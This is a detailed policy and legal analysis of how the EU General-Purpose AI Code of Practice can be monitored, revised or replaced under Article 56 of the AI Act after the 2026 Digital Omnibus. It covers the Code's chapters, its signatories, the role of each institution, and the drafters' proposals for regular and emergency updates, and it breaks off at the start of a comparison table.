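# Revising the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as frontier AI changes

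## What the Code is and what revising it means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary text that developers of large AI models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Whether the Code can keep up with the technology depends partly on the effect of signing it and partly on which of several possible changes "revising" refers to.

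### The duties behind the Code

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that places the model on the EU market, whether or not it is based in the EU (Article 2, reproduced with this year's amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

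Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation, give companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers who release a model under an open licence can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

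Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The Act currently presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse the model). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The open-licence relief does not apply to these models.

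Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model and reduce the risks, but doesn't specify how often to test, who should do it, or how much risk is too much. The Code supplies that detail.

### What a signature does

A company signs the Code by sending the Commission a form that a senior executive has completed. The signature has legal value because of the adequacy assessment, a published finding by the AI Office and the AI Board that the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Board consists of member state representatives who advise on the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* dates the finding to 1 August 2025.

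Since then, signatories have been able to rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. Because their measures may be compared with the Code's, companies that refuse to sign also have some interest in what a revised text would contain.

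The European Commission says in its questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for the matters in that chapter, and any signatory may withdraw at any time. Following the copyright chapter does not settle whether a company has obeyed copyright law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) leaves that question to national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU. The Code does not cover the training summary, for which the Commission issued a separate template.

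### Who wrote it and what the chapters contain

The AI Office opened the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part. Over three rounds of consultation, the experts considered more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the Code was due in May 2025. It instead arrived only three weeks before the duties began to apply.

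The Code contains twelve commitments. Each is a general promise, with measures that set out how the signatory will carry it out. The transparency chapter has one commitment and three measures. The signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form before it places a model on the market, keeps the record for at least ten years, and responds within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model. The copyright chapter has one commitment and five measures. Among other things, the signatory's web crawlers must respect robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists what automated programs may not collect, and the signatory must give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

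The other ten commitments make up the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework (its Framework), which explains how it will assess and limit systemic risk across its models. It then identifies the risks of a given model. Every signatory to the chapter must include four, called the specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The signatory analyses each risk with model evaluations and other methods, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, including at least one tier that none of its models has yet reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again.

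Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report on all this. Afterwards it monitors the model in use and reports serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. Other commitments cover security, responsibility for risk within the company, and record-keeping. Much of the chapter requires "state-of-the-art" methods without naming them, so some of its requirements can become stricter without a change in wording.

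### From publication to enforcement

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, the day after the adequacy finding. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year, and it promised to treat signatories who had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and impose fines. The Commission has begun enforcement with the help of a Code that was already almost thirteen months old.

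The AI Office used the new powers within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that the recipients included Chinese companies, and cautions that a request does not establish a breach.

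### Who has signed

The latest list available, which the European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, showed on 9 September 2026, has 21 companies that signed without leaving out a chapter:

- United States and Canada: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- Europe and elsewhere: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

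Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The transparency and copyright chapters therefore have 21 signatories each, and the safety and security chapter has 22. The figure of 22 overstates that chapter's reach, because the Commission describes it as relevant to a small number of providers, and companies with no systemic-risk model may also choose to sign it.

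Meta had already announced that it would not sign when the Commission published its first list of signatories, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. In September 2026 Meta was still not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Articles 53 and 55 bind all four companies for any model they place on the EU market.

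The list of signatories has also shrunk. Euronews counted 26 at the start, and the same European Commission page had 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight of those were no longer listed, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason on the page. None of the eight is a leading model developer, so their departure has probably had little effect on the chapter on the most capable models.

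### The problem with a fixed text

The experts tried to make the Code "as future-proof as possible", in the Commission's words, but the Commission accepts that it will need periodic updates. Model capabilities have advanced a long way since the Code's release in July 2025. That month, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, though on a corrected and slightly smaller set of problems. Cyber offence, one of the four specified systemic risks, is a more direct example. OpenAI first launched a model that it treated as "High" in cyber capability on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had placed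 GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the next level up. A mathematics score does not measure danger, and the cyber levels are OpenAI's own classification, but a requirement written for the models of mid-2025 may well miss what the models of late 2026 can do. However, if the text changed with every new model, companies could not plan for it, and supervisors could hardly hold a company to a requirement that did not yet exist when the company made its decisions.

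### Four kinds of change

There are four ways to respond, and it is easy to call all of them "updating the Code".

Revising the Code means changing its text and producing a new version. The AI Office may facilitate a revision in response to new technology, a changed risk landscape or experience with the Act, and it has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years. Article 56 of the Act provides the legal basis. The AI Office would share the new text with signatories and invite them to sign it. No revised version had appeared by 4 December 2026.

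Guidance explains how to read the Code without changing its text. One example is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8 dated 28 October 2026. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets that wording using the usual methods of legal interpretation, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. A compliance officer may find the checklist more useful than the measure itself, but the checklist is a set of recommendations, and signatories are still committed to the text of July 2025.

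A signatory can also decide on its own to update its Framework, without any change to the Code. Under Measure 1.3 it reviews the Framework at least once a year after its model reaches the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident or a jump in capability. It records what it changed and why, with a version number and a date, and gives the AI Office unredacted access to the updated Framework within five business days. OpenAI or Google could therefore tighten its tests for cyber offence next month, and that update alone would not require its competitors to do the same.

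Only the EU's legislators can change the AI Act, and a change to it alters the duties themselves, for signatories and non-signatories alike. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gives August 2025 for the duties and August 2026 for the power to fine. If the legislators had rewritten Article 53 or 55, the adequacy finding of August 2025 would have described outdated duties, and the AI Office would have had a reason to reopen the Code even if no new model had come out.

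## What the AI Act says about monitoring and updating codes

The omnibus of July 2026 did not change Articles 53 and 55, but it rewrote Article 56(6), which determines who judges whether a code of practice is good enough for companies to rely on. Websites carry both the old and the new wording, which differ on who makes that judgment.

### The wording now in force

Under the 2024 wording, which RGPD's *Article 56 Codes of practice* reproduces, the AI Office and the AI Board jointly monitored codes, assessed whether they covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and published the result. The Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under powers granted by a law. Approval would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU.

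That text is out of date, because the omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the whole of Article 56(6) with effect from 27 July 2026. The Commission alone now makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes it. The Commission and the Board still share the task of monitoring, but the Commission can no longer give a code general validity. *Article 56 Codes of Practice* has the current wording of all nine paragraphs, which its publisher checked against the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the reference of that consolidated text as 02024R1689-20260727, in which the last eight digits are the date to look for.

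Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" changes little, because Article 3(47) of the Act treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The change to the Board's role is larger. In 2025 no adequacy finding could be made without the Board, but now it only gives an opinion. The Commission must consider that opinion seriously and would probably have to explain any departure from it, but the Commission makes the final decision.

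The legislators explained in recital 41 that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, which is a legal assumption that a company following a given text meets the law. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret it. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* had described signing as bringing a presumption of compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the recital.

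Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the 2024 text refer to an "approved" code without making clear which act counts as approval. Recital 41 also confirms that providers can rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. It cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, but the intended reference is almost certainly Article 55(2).

Before July 2026, the Commission might have used general validity to extend a revised code to companies that had refused to sign it, although the Act never defined what general validity would mean for them. The Commission no longer has that option, so a revised code can now apply directly only to companies that choose it.

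The omnibus has no transitional rule for a code that the AI Office and the Board assessed under the old wording. It also does not withdraw the August 2025 finding, so that finding most likely stands until the Commission replaces it.

### Reporting and monitoring

Article 56(5) requires the AI Office to "aim to ensure" that participants in the Code regularly report how they have carried out their commitments and with what results. Those results are to be measured against key performance indicators "as appropriate".

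The Code has no such indicators. MediaLaws reports that the Commission, in its opinion of 1 August 2025, accepted their absence for now because implementation had barely begun and the participating organisations differed so much in capacity. The Commission encouraged participants to consider developing indicators later.

Without indicators, the AI Office has to rely on Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports, in which each company describes its own tests. These can reveal a great deal about one company, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a measure is failing across all signatories, because companies don't measure the same things. One possible indicator is the share of serious incidents that signatories report within the Code's deadlines. If most companies missed the same deadline, the AI Office would have reason to examine the deadline as well as the companies.

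Article 56(6) is firmer. It says the Commission and the Board "shall regularly monitor and evaluate" whether participants achieve a code's objectives and how much the code contributes to the proper application of the Act. But the paragraph doesn't define "regularly". The only thing it requires the Commission to publish is its assessment of adequacy, so the Commission could conclude that a measure was obsolete without telling anyone outside.

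Article 89 separately allows the AI Office to monitor whether individual providers keep to a code. If an incident happens after a company ignores a measure, the remedy is enforcement, but if it happens even though the company followed the measure carefully, the measure itself may need revision. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to collect cases that would distinguish poor compliance from flawed measures.

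The AI Office does have current information about the technology. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the Office briefed the Advisory Forum, the Act's stakeholder body, on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board also took stock of the technology at its meeting two days later. Uuk's summaries of the two meetings don't mention a revision of the Code.

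### Review and adaptation

Under Article 56(8), the provision on changing a code, the AI Office "shall, as appropriate" work to "encourage and facilitate" reviews of codes and changes to them, "in particular in light of emerging standards". It must also help to assess available standards.

Standards are the only reason for a revision that paragraph 8 names, but the phrase "in particular" allows for others, so new capabilities can also justify one. Article 56 refers to technological development only in paragraph 2(a), which concerns how companies keep their model documentation up to date, not updates to the code itself.

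Recital 116 gives better support to a revision prompted by new capabilities. Under it, the AI Office should encourage the review and adaptation of codes as well as their drafting. To make codes reflect the state of the art, the Office should work with national authorities and may consult civil society and experts, including the Scientific Panel, a body of independent specialists that advises on general-purpose models. A recital can't create a duty, but the AI Office could cite this one if a company argued that it had no grounds to reopen the Code before new standards existed.

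The Act sets no timetable for monitoring or updating codes; the two-year review comes from outside it. The Act also does not specify who writes a revised text or how many rounds of consultation are required. Presumably the rules in paragraphs 3 and 4 on drawing up a code apply again. Under those rules, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to participate, and must aim to take account of everyone affected. A substantially revised text would also need its own adequacy assessment, because the August 2025 finding concerned the July 2025 text. It is unclear whether correcting a definition or shortening a deadline would require one too.

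### Who can trigger a revision

The Act makes only the AI Office responsible for starting a revision. The other bodies can advise, warn or make requests, and in a few cases they can decide related matters.

| Actor | Role | What it can do | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Decides whether to start | Opens a review, invites participants and organises the drafting. Can't make a company sign. | Article 56(1), (3), (7) and (8) |
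| Commission as a whole | Decides on adequacy | Assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. | Article 56(6) |
| AI Board | Advises | Gives an opinion on adequacy and may make recommendations about codes on its own initiative. | Articles 56(6) and 66 |
| Scientific Panel | Warns, and advises if consulted | Sends the AI Office an alert about a model. | Articles 68 and 90, recital 116 |
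| Advisory Forum | Advises on request | Writes opinions for the Board or the Commission. | Article 67 |
| Member states | Advise, and vote on common rules | Sit on the Board. Their authorities may join the drafting if invited. | Articles 56(3), 65 and 98(2) |
| European Parliament | Asks | Presses the Commission, or requests a proposal to amend the Act. | Article 112, and Article 225 of the EU's Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union |
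| Signatories | Ask | Report their experience, take part in drafting if invited and decide whether to sign. | Article 56(3), (5) and (7) |
| Civil society | Asks | May support the drafting and has seats on the Advisory Forum. | Articles 56(3) and 67 |

Among the advisers, the Board is in the strongest position. It can raise the Code on its own initiative, and the Commission needs the Board's opinion whenever it assesses whether the Code is adequate. According to Uuk, the Board has adopted new rules of procedure under which it will elect a chair for two years, starting with its next meeting in early March. That chair could keep a subject on the agenda for longer than a national government that chairs only during its six-month EU presidency. The AI Office could still decline to revise the Code if the Board recommended it.

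The Scientific Panel has the Act's only formal warning power. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category (Springlex, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, 2024). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Panel members can decide at any time, on their own initiative, to prepare an alert (Springlex, *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*), and at least a simple majority of the panel must agree before it is sent (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025).

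Once the alert is complete, the Commission may, after informing the Board, demand documents, evaluate the model or require the provider to act, but it doesn't have to. The alert is always about a model. Suppose the panel sent three alerts in a year about models that could break into computer networks, all from companies that had fully followed the Code. That would be strong evidence for revising the Code's treatment of cyber offence, but Article 90 would not require the AI Office to draw that conclusion.

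The Advisory Forum is further from the decision because it prepares its opinions at the request of the Board or the Commission. Uuk reports that members at the Forum's November meeting discussed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) as one of two possible subjects for its advisory work. The Commission could use such advice in a revision.

Member states have less influence over the Code than they did before the omnibus. They lost their joint role in the adequacy finding. They also lost a vote on giving the Code general validity, an option that has been deleted. The Commission would have had to submit that approval to a committee of national representatives, who can block a draft by qualified majority. A national authority can still ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers against a provider, but such a request concerns the provider's conduct rather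 than the Code.

Article 56 gives Parliament no role. Under Article 225 of the Treaty, Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a change to the Act, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. The Commission must also consider Parliament's views when it evaluates the Act under Article 112, but the first general report isn't due until August 2029. Parliament can veto but not initiate delegated acts, which are measures that let the Commission adjust parts of a law. The Commission can use one to change the Act's lists of what model documentation must contain, and Parliament or the Council then has three months, extendable by three more, to object. If a new list came into force, the Code's Model Documentation Form would have to follow it.

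Article 56(3) gives companies and civil society slightly different roles. The AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, universities and other experts may "support the process". Neither group can require a revision. Providers have more influence in practice because a revised code that none of them signed would be of little use.

Revising the Code may not be campaigners' top priority either. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked for full enforcement of the existing Code and the Act, and for the EU to be able to check what companies claim about their computing power and test results. They addressed the letter to the European Council, the body of national leaders, which has no role under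 Article 56.

### Whether anyone can force a revision

Article 56(8) uses "shall", which normally signals a duty, but the rest of the sentence greatly weakens that duty. "As appropriate" lets the AI Office judge whether and when a review is needed, and "encourage and facilitate" describes an effort rather than a result. The AI Office would probably comply if it consulted companies and experts, considered their suggestions and left the code unchanged.

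The EU's courts are unlikely to force the Commission to update the Code. Under Article 265 of the Treaty, a member state, the Parliament or the Council can ask the Court of Justice to declare that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, but must first call on the Commission to act. The applicant has to identify something the Commission was obliged to do, so the claim usually fails if the Commission had discretion over whether to act. A private organisation would also have to show that the missing act concerned it directly, so campaigners who believed the Code was dangerously out of date would have almost no legal way to get a new one.

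A claim about monitoring would be stronger, because Article 56(6) requires the Commission and the Board to monitor codes "regularly", without the qualifier "as appropriate". If the Commission did nothing for several years, a member state might well win. But the Commission could comply with the judgment by evaluating the Code and concluding that it was adequate.

Even an AI Office determined to update a code would also face a practical obstacle, because Article 56 gives no institution the power to amend a code by decision. A new version would need drafters, an adequacy assessment and signatures, as the first one did, and the AI Office can't supply the signatures itself.

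This benefits companies, since nobody can force a sudden rewrite after an alarming incident, and drafting a revision would take long enough that companies would probably see it coming. But the timing depends on the AI Office's judgement, and the Act gives outsiders no way to correct that judgement if the AI Office waits too long.

### Losing an adequacy finding

The Commission has one powerful tool against an outdated code, which is to find that the code is no longer adequate. Article 56(6) contains no procedure for withdrawing a finding of adequacy, but the Commission must keep evaluating codes, which would make little sense if its first finding were final. The Commission could most naturally reverse its August 2025 finding by publishing a new assessment after obtaining the Board's opinion. This would require neither an implementing act nor a vote of the member states, and the Act prescribes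 no notice period.

The test in Article 56(6) is whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and new capabilities don't automatically change the answer. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate models with methods that reflect the state of the art, so that duty becomes more demanding as the technology advances, as do the Code's own requirements. A model much better at hacking than any available in 2025 would call for better tests under the existing wording. The Commission would have a stronger case for finding the Code inadequate if legislators added a duty, or if experience showed that a company could carry out every measure in the Code and still leave a systemic risk unassessed.

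The lack of performance indicators is another possible ground for rejecting the Code. The Commission accepted the gap because implementation was at an early stage, a reason that will weaken every year. However, Article 56(4) calls for indicators only "as appropriate", so their absence alone would be a weak reason to reject all of it.

A finding can cover only part of the Code. According to MediaLaws, in 2025 the Commission compared the transparency and copyright chapters with different parts of Article 53, and the safety and security chapter with Article 55. It could presumably withdraw its approval of the safety and security chapter and keep its approval of the other two. Companies that signed that chapter would then be in the same position as those that didn't.

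For a signatory, a negative finding could be a far more abrupt change than a revision. A company might have built its whole testing programme around the safety and security chapter, then find that following it no longer counted as evidence of compliance. The general EU principle of legal certainty would give it an argument for a transition period, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine, but neither would settle what the company should do next. The Commission would also lose its main yardstick for enforcement, which it began only in August 2026. It is much more likely to arrange a revision first and then assess the new text. The possibility of a negative finding may be most useful for persuading reluctant companies to accept changes.

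### Whether the Commission could write the rules itself

If the Code lost its adequacy finding, the obvious replacement would be binding rules from the Commission. Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 through an implementing act, subject to the vote of national representatives described above. Unlike the Code, these rules would apply to every provider, including Meta and any other company that has refused to sign. The difficulty is that the sentence granting this power begins "if, by 2 August 2025", and then requires either that a code cannot be finalised or that the AI Office finds the code inadequate in its assessment under paragraph 6.

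One can read the date as applying only to the first condition. The second condition has its own "if" and no date, and it refers to an assessment that is now part of a continuing cycle of evaluation. On this reading, the Commission could find the Code inadequate in 2027 and then issue common rules. This would also fit the provision's purpose, which is to give companies more than the Act's general wording to guide them.

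The other reading limits the power to the first code, and the evidence for it is somewhat better. Article 56(9) begins by requiring codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, so it seems to be written for the launch of the system. Recital 117 also supports this reading. It describes common rules as an option if, by the time the Act's rules become applicable, a code either can't be finalised or isn't considered adequate, which attaches the time limit to both conditions. By contrast, Article 50(7), on codes for labelling AI-generated content, lets the Commission adopt common rules whenever it finds a code inadequate, with no date. The European Union's legislators restated that undated power in the omnibus and rewrote Article 56(6) in the same regulation, but left the date in Article 56(9) unchanged.

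No court has had to decide the question, and the omnibus doesn't settle it. The legislators may have left paragraph 9 alone because they thought it already covered later findings, or because they had no reason to think about it once the Code existed. A company facing common rules in 2027 could seriously argue that the Commission had lost the power to make them in 2025.

If that argument succeeded, the Commission would lose the fallback. It could still enforce Articles 53 and 55 directly, but only company by company, with no general text setting out in advance what it expected of the others. For such a text, it would have to rely on a revised code, technical standards, or new legislation from the Parliament and the Council.

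## The drafters' plan for updates and what the Commission adopted

Article 56 leaves the timing and method of a revision to the AI Office. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, four months before the final text, contains a proposal from the independent experts writing the Code for how the Office should use that freedom. The rest of the draft consisted mainly of commitments for companies to make, but the experts called this proposal a recommendation to the AI Office, and they could not make the Office follow it.

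### The three mechanisms in Appendix 2

According to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy paper from the European think tank interface, rules that are too specific become obsolete before anyone can apply them, while vague rules leave companies unsure how to comply. The AI Act's wording is deliberately broad, and the European standards bodies that would normally supply the detail can take years to do so.

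The drafters wanted measures specific enough for companies to know how to meet them, in a text that was easy to update. One technique was to refer to sources that others keep current, such as incident databases, risk registers and AI Office guidance, so that companies would have to follow those sources as they changed. The drafters also expected that some models, such as certain models used in AI agents, might eventually need their own measures.

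Appendix 2 addressed changes that this technique could not accommodate. It covered only the part of the Code on models with systemic risk, which the drafters wanted to keep proportionate to the risks.

The main mechanism was a review of the Code every two years, with changes where necessary. The drafters described it as an opportunity for a "comprehensive overhaul". The AI Office would encourage and facilitate the review, and could propose a streamlined process for it. The Office would then assess whether the new Code was adequate, and providers could sign it.

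Between reviews, the AI Office would support companies with guidance. The drafters thought a review every two years was a poor way to keep up with best practice, international approaches and new standards, so they wanted everyone to interpret the Code in light of the Office's guidance. This guidance would have had considerable force because the draft's glossary defined "state-of-the-art" to include methods the Office had confirmed in guidance and to exclude any model evaluation method it had listed as insufficient. If the Office had listed a multiple-choice quiz about hacking as an insufficient test of cyber capability, signatories could no longer have relied on the quiz, even though the Code's text had not changed.

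The last mechanism was the emergency update, meant to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm or to limit the damage. It would take less time to issue and adopt than an ordinary revision, and the AI Office would check afterwards whether it had been necessary.

The drafters admitted that they had not worked out the details and asked for suggestions on the procedure and a suitable forum. They did not say who would issue an emergency update. Since the AI Office was to review the update afterwards, they may have had another body in mind or expected the Office to review its own decision. They also did not say whether companies would have to agree to it. The draft's preamble preserved "the need for Signatories to sign such updates" and made no exception for emergencies, so under the draft even an urgent change would probably have needed signatures.

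### Why critics of the draft welcomed the plan

Two organisations that disagreed about much of the draft both liked Appendix 2. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, called regular updates essential in *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the draft. It argued that with a review already planned, companies could concentrate on the risks of most immediate concern without having to predict the state of the technology years ahead.

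Hugging Face also wanted the drafters to shorten the list of risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess. It accepted cyber offence, which it thought developers could measure and reduce. It objected to the other three:

- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it cited a study that found no immediate risk from the models of the time.
- On harmful manipulation, it complained that developers would decide for themselves what counted as "harmful".
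- It considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

Hugging Face argued that a large company could produce some test results on these subjects, but a small open developer could not prove it had been diligent about a risk that scientists had no agreed way to measure. It therefore asked the drafters to move the three risks to the list of optional risks in the next draft, at least until the first review in two years. The drafters kept all four risks compulsory in the final Code.

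Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, wanted later versions to be tougher. She said the drafters had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft, narrowed the range of risks and apparently cut back protection for whistleblowers. She expected the Code to work for the time being as a useful compliance tool without doing much to raise the standard of safety, because much of what remained was existing company practice or promises companies had already made under international agreements. Marcus welcomed both regular and emergency updates because they might produce a stronger code over time.

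Maiziere (2025) was more neutral. *EU’s AI Code of Practice*, a summary for members of the British technology trade association techUK, treated the appendix as an acknowledgement that the Code would have to change with the technology.

Support for regular updates therefore came from critics who wanted the Code to change in opposite directions. This probably made the 2025 text easier to accept, since each side could treat its defeats as temporary. It also means the first review is unlikely to be purely technical. If the AI Office reopens the list of compulsory risks to add something about AI agents, for instance, it will have to hear again from those who want the list shorter.

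None of these three responses took up the drafters' request for an emergency procedure. Only Marcus mentioned emergencies, and she did not suggest who should declare one.

### From the draft to the final text

By July the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter had made the recommendation in a public statement. They wrote that the Commission should present an updating mechanism together with the Code, for their own chapter and ideally for all three. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, reproduces the statement above the chapter on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

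The drafters again asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, to give providers predictability. They said independent experts and other stakeholders should contribute, but the process need not be as thorough as the nine-month one they had just finished. They also again asked the AI Office to issue guidance continuously as the technology developed.

The chairs had changed their description of emergency updates since March. They now wanted them "only in very rare and exceptional cases", but said that such an update could take effect immediately. After four more months of consultation, they still did not say who would issue one or whether signatories would have to agree first.

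The chapter contains less about revision than the draft did. In the draft's preamble, signatories recognised that the Code would be subject to regular review, and that the AI Office might encourage updates to reflect advances in AI, emerging standards, societal changes and new systemic risks. The final version's ten recitals include no equivalent. The recital on future-proofing is about companies regularly updating their own risk management as models improve.

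The adopted text kept a role for guidance from the AI Office. In another recital, signatories agree to read the chapter in accordance with any such guidance and to interpret its measures by their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so that the chapter remains relevant as AI develops. For a timetable of changes to the text, companies have to look to the Commission.

### What the Commission promised

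In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission says that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined process for reviews and updates. Both points closely follow Appendix 2. The Commission went further than the drafters by applying its promise to the whole Code, including the transparency and copyright chapters.

Under the FAQ, the AI Office "will" review the Code, but it "may" facilitate formal updates, "may" propose a faster process and "may" issue guidance. As under Article 56(8), the Office could meet its only firm commitment without changing the Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), a news report from a digital policy project, described the Office as expected to coordinate *updates* at least every two years, which is more than the FAQ promises. The FAQ is a web page, so the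 Commission could change the interval without any formal procedure.

The Commission also dealt with monitoring in its opinion of 1 August 2025, which found the Code adequate. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in the opinion that the AI Board would issue a separate assessment. The law firm Casalonga reported in *Entry into force of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Board had also confirmed the Code as adequate.

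Accounts of the opinion give slightly different reasons for a future update. CADE lists technological developments, emerging risks and experience from enforcement. *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (Werner, 2025), written for an AI auditing firm, lists the first two but replaces the third with incidents involving general-purpose models. Both lists come close to the grounds in the Commission's FAQ, since a serious incident would almost certainly count as a change in the risk landscape.

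None of these grounds has a threshold, such as a number of serious incidents or a level of capability, so they allow the AI Office to act but don't specify when it will. When OpenAI placed a model at "Critical" in cyber capability in September 2026, a competitor could not have worked out from them whether a revision would follow. In March, the drafters had suggested a narrower ground, under which the AI Office would monitor and review measures that companies might circumvent or that the drafters had specified badly. That would now fall under experience with applying the Act, one of the grounds in the FAQ.

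The drafters removed key performance indicators from the third draft and told stakeholders not to expect them in the final text. But Werner reports that the Commission, in its opinion on the code, encouraged exploring performance metrics and expanding reporting obligations over time in future versions. If the Commission follows this up, the first revision will probably give signatories more to report, regardless of how the technology has changed.

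A review also depends on somebody noticing that the technology has changed. In their July statement, the chairs praised the AI Office's staff but said the Office was so short of people and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier developments. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Companies can supply some of this foresight themselves. Each signatory to the safety and security chapter must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached, and it may use forecasts made with other providers. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports discussions aimed at showing how capabilities may evolve across the sector. If several companies expected to reach a new cyber tier within the same six months,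 the AI Office could start a revision before the models existed.

### Proposal and procedure compared

The table compares what the drafters requested in March and July 2025 with the procedure the Commission describes in its FAQ. The last column also reflects the final chapter's recital on guidance.

| | Trigger | Who acts | Consultation | Time needed | Effect |
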